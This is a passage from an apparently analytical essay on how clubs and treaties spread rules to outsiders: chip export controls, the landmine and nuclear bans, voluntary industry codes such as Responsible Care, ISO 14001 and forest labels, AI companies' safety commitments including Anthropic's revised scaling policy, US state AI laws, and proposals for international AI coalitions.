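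The controls appear to have affected Chinese models much less than hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated the American lead at only about six months, though nobody knows how short it would be without the controls. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was access to chips, not money, which suggests that the controls matter. But smuggling, renting and more efficient training have clearly made up for part of the loss.

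### Delaying a rival or persuading it

A ban that only delays a rival still gives club members time to stay ahead, build defences or negotiate. To persuade the rival to join, they have to offer the technology on terms the rival prefers to continuing without it.

In an invented example, a country loses 10 a year without foreign chips and needs eight years to make its own, losing 80 in total. It would lose 6 a year by accepting the club's rules, or 120 over 20 years, so it stays out. If making its own chips would take 15 years, it would lose 150 by staying out and would do better to join. But if smugglers then supplied half the chips it needs, that loss would fall to 75 and it would do better to stay out.

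The timing of the offer also matters. Suppose the club waits ten of those 15 years to make one. The country then has only five years of losses left, worth 50, while joining would cost 60 over the remaining ten years, so an offer that would have worked at the start now fails. If the club never makes an offer, the size of the loss makes no difference, because accepting the rules would not bring the country any chips.

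Since 1992, nuclear suppliers have offered reactors and fuel to countries that accept full safeguards. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to doing the same for chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule aimed to give advanced chips and models to destinations willing to accept certain safety and security measures. Data-centre operators could win approval by meeting security requirements, which Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* says were due to apply from January 2026. The government abandoned the rule before enforcing it, so nobody found out how many countries would have accepted its conditions.

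The United Arab Emirates accepted individual terms. Its main AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025, Washington approved selling G42 up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Denial had given the United States influence over a country that badly wanted American chips and had no realistic way to make its own. The conditions were mainly meant to keep the chips and the technology away from China. They did not require G42 to limit what it trained or to let outside inspectors test its models.

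China has never been offered chips in return for accepting rules on frontier AI. The conditions on H200 sales protect American supply and security, and meeting them would not give China access to the most advanced chips. In 2024, Belfield proposed letting countries buy advanced chips if they submitted to international safeguards, and later plans for AI coalitions also use this idea.

The United States and China have been discussing AI safety despite the chip controls. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for these talks (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ng (2026),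 in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the dispute over chip controls as unresolved.

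## Weapons bans that rely on reputation

The 1997 landmine treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons offer countries no market access or technology for joining and impose no penalty for staying out. Their supporters rely on reputation, as do the sponsors of most international declarations on AI. The landmine ban has changed what many governments do, including some that never joined, but five European members left it between December 2025 and February 2026. The nuclear ban has attracted about half of the world's countries, but none with nuclear weapons.

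### How a ban is meant to affect outsiders

A group of willing states first bans a weapon completely, so that no government can defend its own use as responsible. Campaigners then name the governments and companies that carry on. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), for example, says on its home page that most countries support the nuclear ban, asks "Does yours?" and lets visitors look up the answer.

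Governments that stay out of a weapons ban may lose support at home, and banks may stop lending to the companies that make the weapon. Allies that have joined may refuse to help use it. The United States has never joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. In 2016, Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced that it would stop producing them, citing falling orders and the political climate.

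Reputational pressure requires little of members, so they can keep it up for decades. But it works only on governments and companies that care what the campaigners' audience thinks.

### How willing states wrote the landmine treaty

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes close, and can kill civilians decades after a war. Six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Governments first discussed mines under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed to tighten the rules but did not ban mines, since any one member could block a ban.

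That October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Only states that endorsed this goal could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo, where a two-thirds vote could settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The others refused, and the United States withdrew from the talks. In December, 122 governments signed.

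Members must stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines at once. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). The campaign's researchers do most of the monitoring, but they have no power to inspect and rely on public information and a network of local contacts.

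The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 members by November 2026, according to the mine-clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (*2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2026). They include Britain, France, Germany and Italy, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran or either Korea.

### What outsiders did

Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in production, a virtual end to transfers and the destruction of more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Members destroyed most of those mines, which was a real concession.

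Countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty also changed their behavior, though less than members did. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 12 non-members that still develop, produce or acquire them, including China, India, Russia and Singapore. Campaigners estimated non-members' stockpiles at about 160 million mines in 1999 and now estimate them at less than 50 million. Open trade in the mines has almost disappeared, although the treaty cannot stop one non-member from selling to another.

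The record on use is worse. Landmine Monitor reports extensive use by Myanmar and Russia, and its researchers also named Iran at the launch of their 2025 report, according to UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). All three are outside the treaty.

The United States has kept to much of the Mine Ban Treaty without joining it. It has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and it halted exports in 1992, five years before the treaty. But each president could change the policy. Barack Obama limited American use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Trump's second administration moved to drop it again in December 2025. Biden also decided in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. Mine survivors protested the decision at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia later that month, according to Human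 Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025).

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition. But casualties are a poor measure of whether governments respect the ban, because they can also result from past fighting. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 in Myanmar, where the army and its opponents are both laying mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where people are returning to areas contaminated by earlier fighting.

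### Stigma or lack of military need

A government that lays no mines may fear disgrace or may have no use for them. Most of western Europe had no hostile army on its borders in 1997, so its restraint is weak evidence that stigma works. Mines also deteriorate, and an army that scraps old ones without replacing them may only be saving money.

Better evidence comes from states that had a use for mines and gave them up anyway. Finland had long planned to use mines to defend its border with Russia, which is about 1,300 kilometres long. It stayed out of the treaty for more than a decade, joined in 2012 as one of the last EU members to do so, and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. Nobody had threatened it with tariffs or offered it market access. Finland is probably the clearest case of a holdout joining this treaty because of concern for its reputation, although its government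 also considered Russia much less dangerous then than it does now.

Governments' excuses can also show that they care about the ban. In 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their disputed border and, according to Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025), presented evidence that newly laid mines had injured its soldiers. Both countries are members, and Cambodia denies the charge. Ukraine, another member, has apparently used some mines against the Russian invasion. A member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends, so in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, which has no clause allowing suspension. Ukraine would not have bothered to find a legal formula if it did not care about the ban, but it cared more about the invasion.

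States outside a ban seem most willing to comply when other weapons can do the same job and when they remain legally free to change their minds. They can also comply with only the parts they find easy. South Korea, for example, has banned exports of anti-personnel mines since the 1990s but relies on minefields along its border with North Korea.

### The European withdrawals

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. The Kyiv Independent's *Poland, Baltics to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty* adds that they wanted to consider every measure that could strengthen deterrence. Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave too. Withdrawal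 takes effect six months after a member notifies the UN.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

No member had left the Mine Ban Treaty before these withdrawals. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls them the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, a type of treaty that bans a weapon mainly because of the harm it does to civilians.

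The governments are also moving to obtain mines now that they are free to do so. Finland plans to buy a million domestically made mines for €100 million (Militarnyi, *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million*, 2026), which would roughly replace the stock it destroyed. Lithuania planned to start production with Finland's cooperation in early 2026 (Brussels Signal, 2025).

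The threat from Russia had raised the value of mines, while the damage to a country's reputation from leaving had probably fallen because several countries were leaving together. In an invented example, mines are worth 1 to a government in peacetime and 3 when it fears invasion. Leaving the treaty damages its reputation by 5 if it goes alone but only by 2 if four neighbours go too. The government therefore leaves only if it fears invasion and its neighbours leave with it. The five governments also cared most about the opinion of their NATO allies, who sympathised and did not punish them.

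Russia had never joined the landmine treaty, so the treaty restrained only one side of the border. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, renounced nuclear weapons together, and each could see the other accepting the same inspections.

Norway also borders Russia, but it decided to stay in the treaty. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict. In *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), Human Rights Watch hopes that this decision will encourage others in the region. Lebanon gave up less than Finland had, because it had never produced or exported mines and was mainly a victim of those left by earlier wars. The other recent newcomers, Tonga and the Marshall Islands, gave up nothing of military importance. The three newcomers partly offset the loss of five members in number, but they cannot make up for the lost restraint of countries that would otherwise lay mines.

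The ban still affects the countries that left, through allies that remain. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) reports that Sweden's defence research agency warned in November 2026 that the country's strict reading of the treaty keeps its forces from planning or operating alongside Finnish mines. Swedish soldiers could face legal risks while serving with NATO's forces in Finland. Supporters of weapons bans hope for such obstacles because they make the weapon less convenient to use. But Sweden could remove them by reading the treaty more loosely, and allies may press Sweden to do so if Finland's defence is the priority.

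### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons follows the same method. Its supporters could not get a ban through the UN's consensus-based disarmament forum, so they negotiated one under the General Assembly, where no state had a veto. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it entered into force in January 2021. *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026) lists 75 full members as of September 2026 and 25 countries that had signed but not ratified. The landmine treaty had more than 140 members at the same age.

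None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that NATO's members, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection, have not joined either. Nearly all the countries that did join had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons. The ban adds some duties, such as refusing to host another country's weapons, but few members had to change much. It therefore has to work mainly by influencing countries that haven't joined, and there is little evidence that it does.

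In January 2018, ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, partly because of changing international attitudes. A survey that campaigners published in early 2025 found that the number of financial institutions with substantial investments in such companies had fallen from 287 to 260 in a year, but the value of the shares and bonds they held had risen by more than $100 billion. Rising share prices can account for much of that increase, and the survey does not show why the number of institutions fell. Companies with guaranteed government contracts have had no obvious trouble raising money.

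NATO policy has moved away from the treaty. The alliance formally opposes it, and no NATO member has joined. Germany and Norway observed the first two meetings of the treaty's members, in 2022 and 2023, but stayed away from the third in 2025. Finland and Sweden also observed the first meeting, then joined NATO and came under its nuclear protection.

Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog found in 2020 that about three quarters of people in Japan wanted their country to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but the government has not done so. The survey cannot show that the treaty changed anyone's mind, because opposition to nuclear weapons in Japan goes back to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

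The nuclear ban requires a much bigger sacrifice than the landmine ban did. Most armies in 1997 could replace mines with other weapons, and many had no immediate use for them. Nuclear-armed governments believe that their weapons prevent invasion or nuclear attack, and no conventional weapon does that as cheaply. In this respect, these governments are more like Finland, which decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, than Italy, which signed the treaty in 1997.

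### The argument over these treaties

Supporters of the nuclear ban deny that the weapons provide any security. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, members adopted a declaration condemning "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that eliminating the weapons is the only guarantee against their use (allAfrica, 2026). Supporters do not expect the nuclear powers to sign soon, but they argue that states outlawed other weapons before getting rid of them, and that citizens and future governments can build on a clear prohibition.

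They also point to benefits that don't depend on the nuclear powers. The conference agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, although Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) notes that members put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

INEW's *Statement on Proposed Mine Ban Treaty Withdrawal from Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns*, a joint statement by disarmament campaigns, calls mines an indiscriminate weapon "of limited military utility". If that is right, the five governments have accepted a danger to their own civilians for little protection. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research institute, writes in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* that their departure erodes the norm. A ban that members drop when they feel threatened does little to protect civilians in wartime, when they most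 need it.

Sceptics reply that the landmine ban restrains the wrong side. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* (2026) asks whether such norms suit a conflict where one of the main powers systematically breaks the rules. Campaigners can embarrass a minister in Helsinki, where newspapers and opposition parties will take up the complaint, but they have no comparable influence in Moscow or Pyongyang. NATO governments similarly object that the nuclear ban puts pressure on democracies without removing any Russian or Chinese warheads.

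The sceptics are right that the pressure is uneven, but this does not make mines useful. Russia's minefields badly slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, however, which is strong evidence that mines can still matter in a large war and makes it hard to defend the campaigners' claim that they have limited use. It is too early to judge the campaigners' warning about civilians. Finland says it will keep its mines in storage unless it faces a war, so for now they pose little danger to people near the border.

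## Clubs of companies

Companies also have clubs, which they usually join by signing a voluntary code of conduct. A company that doesn't sign can lose orders, whereas the risk for a government that stays out of a weapons ban is criticism. This commercial pressure has spread some codes to most of the world, with mixed effects on how their members behave.

### What a company gains by joining

Customers can't see how a distant factory handles its waste, so a factory that handles it well gets little credit. Joining a voluntary code gives the factory a label that outsiders recognise. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash apply Buchanan's theory to such codes. They treat the label as the club benefit because only members can use it, whereas any company can cut pollution on its own.

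A club's label may win its members customers or goodwill from regulators. Insurers can reward members too. The mutual insurer of American nuclear plants, for example, considers the ratings of the industry's own safety body when it sets premiums. After an accident, a company can point to its membership as evidence that it was not negligent.

Companies in a distrusted industry share a reputation, so an explosion at one chemical plant turns the public against all chemical companies. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This gives companies an incentive to free-ride. Jennifer Nash observes that a company can enjoy many of a trade association's achievements, such as successful lobbying, without joining it.

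A code without checks can attract the companies that least deserve its label. Suppose the label is worth 4 to any company. A clean company spends 1 on paperwork to get it and gains 3. A dirty company would also have to spend 10 on new equipment to follow the code, so it stays out if auditors check. If nobody checks, it can do the paperwork, skip the equipment and also gain 3. In practice, the label may be worth more to the dirty company, because it has more complaints to deflect. Once customers notice that dirty companies have the label, it loses its value and clean companies have less reason to stay.

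### A chemical code without inspectors

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a code called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership at the end of the decade. The American version listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions, and companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had not done so for breaking the code.

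In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic-release reports that plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then calculated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty.

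Large, well-known companies that worked mainly in chemicals were the most likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Dirtier companies were also more likely to be members. Many had belonged to the association before it adopted the code, so their membership alone does not show that the label attracted them. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 also tended to be dirtier than those that stayed out, which is better evidence that the label attracted dirtier companies.

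Membership did not make companies cut their emissions faster. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but that difference lost statistical significance once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they are cautious about claiming that the code did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier in comparison with non-members.

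The code covers accidents as well as emissions. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found in 2013 that membership reduced accidents at chemical plants by more than half. An accident costs the company money and makes the news, so managers have reasons to prevent one even if nobody checks whether they follow the code.

The American association later tightened the programme. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and required outside verification of a new security programme. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that effective codes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance.

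After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute's job was easier because there were few companies and regulation limited competition among them.

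### How customers spread an environmental standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, launched its environmental standard ISO 14001 in 1996. A certified site must have a written environmental policy, measurable targets, trained staff and a senior manager in charge. The site sets its own targets, as with Responsible Care, but an outside auditor checks the management system every year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

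Many companies pay for certification because their customers require it. General Motors, Ford and BMW, for example, require it of overseas suppliers. In *Racing to the Bottom*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) studied 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged companies to adopt the standard only if their country's main export markets had already adopted it.

In *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, Berliner and Prakash extended the analysis to 129 countries from 1997 to 2009. They measured the pressure on each country by averaging the number of certified sites in its export markets, weighted by each market's share of its exports. A country that sends 60 percent of its exports to a market with 10,000 certified sites and 40 percent to one with 1,000 would score 6,400. If the shares were reversed, it would score 4,600, even with the same total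 exports.

They found that this pressure worked only on countries with high levels of corruption. A foreign buyer learns little from a private certificate if it trusts the country's environmental inspectors, but more if it suspects them of taking bribes. The EU's carbon border charge, by contrast, has prompted carbon pricing mainly in richer countries. One likely reason for the difference is that an exporter can get a certificate without waiting for its government to pass a law.

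The evidence for this export effect is fairly strong. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes, 2019) reviewed 20 years of studies and found a real effect even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Responsible Care has spread in a similar way. *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* (Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash, 2019) tracked its adoption by national chemical associations, which now cover 67 countries. Associations were much more likely to adopt it if their companies exported to countries already in the programme, while the total volume of chemical trade made no difference. Each country that joins therefore adds to the pressure on its suppliers, much as in the domino theory of trade agreements.

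Certification seems to improve behaviour a little. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American sites regulated under the Clean Air Act and concluded that certified sites complied with the law better than they would have without certification. *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution* (2013) found that a 1 percent increase in certification was associated with about 0.064 percent less sulphur dioxide pollution. Audits probably help explain why ISO 14001 has a better record on pollution than Responsible Care, although Berliner and Prakash mention anecdotal evidence that auditors rarely fail the companies that hire them.

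In 1997, Japan had more certified sites than any other country in Berliner and Prakash's data, with 713. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 676,232 certificates worldwide, of which 381,019, or 56 percent, are in China. A standard that needed no treaty has therefore been widely adopted in a country that political clubs often struggle to include. But it requires only paperwork and modest investment from companies, and nothing that would threaten their business.

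### A strict forest label and its rival

Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Environmental groups and some timber businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) the next year to certify well-managed forests. The council divides votes equally among economic, social and environmental members, so industry cannot control it. Under pressure from campaigners, large retailers such as B&Q in Britain and Home Depot in the United States promised to favour certified wood.

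Many producers responded by creating their own labels. The American Forest and Paper Association started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s, at first without outside audits. In 1999, European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which recognises national schemes, including the American one. These labels let landowners offer buyers a certificate without accepting the council's rules.

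*Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compared this contest in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, Britain and Sweden. Producers were more likely to support the FSC where they depended on exports to demanding customers and where a few large companies dominated the industry. Sweden's big forest companies supported it, for example, while many small landowners preferred its rival.

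By the mid-2020s, the rival label, PEFC, covered nearly 300 million hectares and the FSC about 160 million, with many forests certified under both. But competition also made the industry schemes stricter. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative added outside audits and separated from the trade association that had created it. Christine Overdevest concluded in 2010 that repeated public comparisons with the FSC had pushed its competitors to raise their standards.

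The FSC changed many forests that it never certified, but it could not make producers accept its rules, because enough buyers were satisfied with the alternative label. Most certified forest is in Europe and North America, although the destruction of tropical forests had prompted much of the original campaign. The producers that most worried campaigners often sold to local buyers who did not ask for either label.

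### What AI companies have signed

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included the leading American developers, Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. The chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and China's 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek did not join, but in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies signed separate commitments from a Chinese industry alliance.

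Each Seoul signer promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The framework had to define what level of risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Companies set their own thresholds, and there was no inspector or penalty.

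By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise of transparency by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The complaint brought bad publicity, but the agreement gave nobody the power to enforce it.

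The Frontier Model Forum is a smaller and more exclusive club. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members fund safety research and, under an agreement announced in March 2025, share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This information is a club benefit. The forum does not decide whether a member may release a model. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten companies and six countries signed in November 2026, sets no common risk limits either.

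The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires them to document their models, respect copyright and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks. About two dozen companies signed the code at the start. The table shows the positions of some of the main developers at the end of 2025.

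| Company | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Founders | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Joined 2024 | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Joined 2024 | Refused |
| xAI | Signed | Outside | Safety chapter only |
| Mistral | Signed | Outside | Signed |
| Zhipu | Signed | Outside | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Outside | Did not sign |

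Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI accepted the safety and security chapter but objected to other parts, particularly those on copyright.

Companies that refused to sign the code faced few consequences at first. The European Commission said that they would have to prove compliance in other ways and could expect more requests for information, but it had no power to fine any developer of general-purpose AI until August 2026. The maximum fine is now 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, that would be about $6 billion on its 2025 revenue. Signers can face the same fines, although the Commission may take their commitments into account. Meta's refusal therefore exempted neither Meta nor its competitors from the law.

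### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, went further than most voluntary codes. It matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did, and its original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

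Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, which Anthropic (2026) credits to its example. The British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the two companies may have had other reasons.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the unconditional pledge. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which the danger to society depends on every developer, and if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions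 to avoid slowing development*.

The company also gave reasons that had less to do with competition. It had expected its capability thresholds to give clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, a model might pass every quick test of biological knowledge without anyone knowing whether it would help someone make a weapon. The US government had also shown little interest in safety rules. And a single company probably could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers.

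Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and the delay lasts as long as the lead does. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor close to building such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's own are weaker. It makes no promise to wait in a close race against even one careless company. If three of the four leading developers adopted this rule and the fourth refused, none of the three would be bound to delay.

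Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. They also ask why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The pledge was weaker than it looked, as the critics say, because rivals could not rely on a promise that Anthropic was free to rewrite before it became hard to keep. Anthropic kept to its policy while the burden was manageable. In May 2025, it introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, a step whose burden it considered reasonable. It then removed the pledge before ever having to pause, and issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

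Anthropic's argument about competition is still serious. By stopping alone, it could have given up a great deal without protecting much, like a state that stops fishing while others continue. Its main rivals had not committed unconditionally to their own safeguards. OpenAI's framework had said since April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind had described its own measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Other companies copied Anthropic in publishing a framework, which demanded little of them, but Anthropic itself dropped the more demanding promise to stop regardless of what competitors did.

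### When a law covers every large developer

A law can remove the advantage a competitor gains by staying outside a code. Anthropic and GovAI describe the companies' voluntary frameworks as a basis for later legislation. Lawmakers could copy a practice that several companies had already shown worked, and those companies had less reason to oppose a law requiring it. Anthropic endorsed California's law before it passed.

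| Law | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

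The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Meta and xAI cannot avoid these duties by declining to sign, as they could with all or part of the EU code. But a foreign developer with little revenue may fall below the threshold, even if people in California can download its models. The laws are therefore much more likely to cover large American holdouts than a company like DeepSeek.

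These laws also make only the easier part of the voluntary codes mandatory. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer writes that framework and may change it as long as it publishes its reasons. The law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it is trivial for the largest developers.

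The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, adds the outside checks that Responsible Care originally lacked. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its effect will depend largely on how willing auditors are to report failures, since a company that pays for its own audit can look for a more lenient firm the next year.

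## Proposals for an AI coalition that grows

California, New York and Illinois can regulate AI companies that do business there, but they cannot stop another country from allowing what they forbid. Four proposals would start with a group of countries and give the others reasons to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies how well countries regulate AI. Belfield would let countries buy advanced chips only if they accept inspections. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls on the United States and China to lead a halt to developing AI much smarter than humans.

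| | Certification | Chips for inspections | Coalition of democracies | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | A few major countries | The US and allies that supply chips | Democracies | The US and China |
| What members must do | License frontier AI to a common standard | Accept safeguards and track chips | Test models, restrict chip exports, reject AI-powered repression | Stop large training runs and some research |
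| What outsiders lose | Sales of AI products to members, and possibly chips | Advanced chips | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Chips, trade and, as a last resort, their AI facilities |
| What joiners gain | Market access and help with regulation | Advanced chips | Chips, economic benefits and defence | Supervised computing power and aid |
| Where China stands | Free to seek certification | Probably outside at first | Outside and cut off from chips | A founder |

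### Certifying countries on the aviation model

The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each government supervises its airlines, and publishes the results. It cannot ground a plane, so national regulators impose the penalties. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to supervise them properly.

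Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for civilian AI. To qualify, a government would have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. The suggested threshold for a large run is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could be enough to begin.

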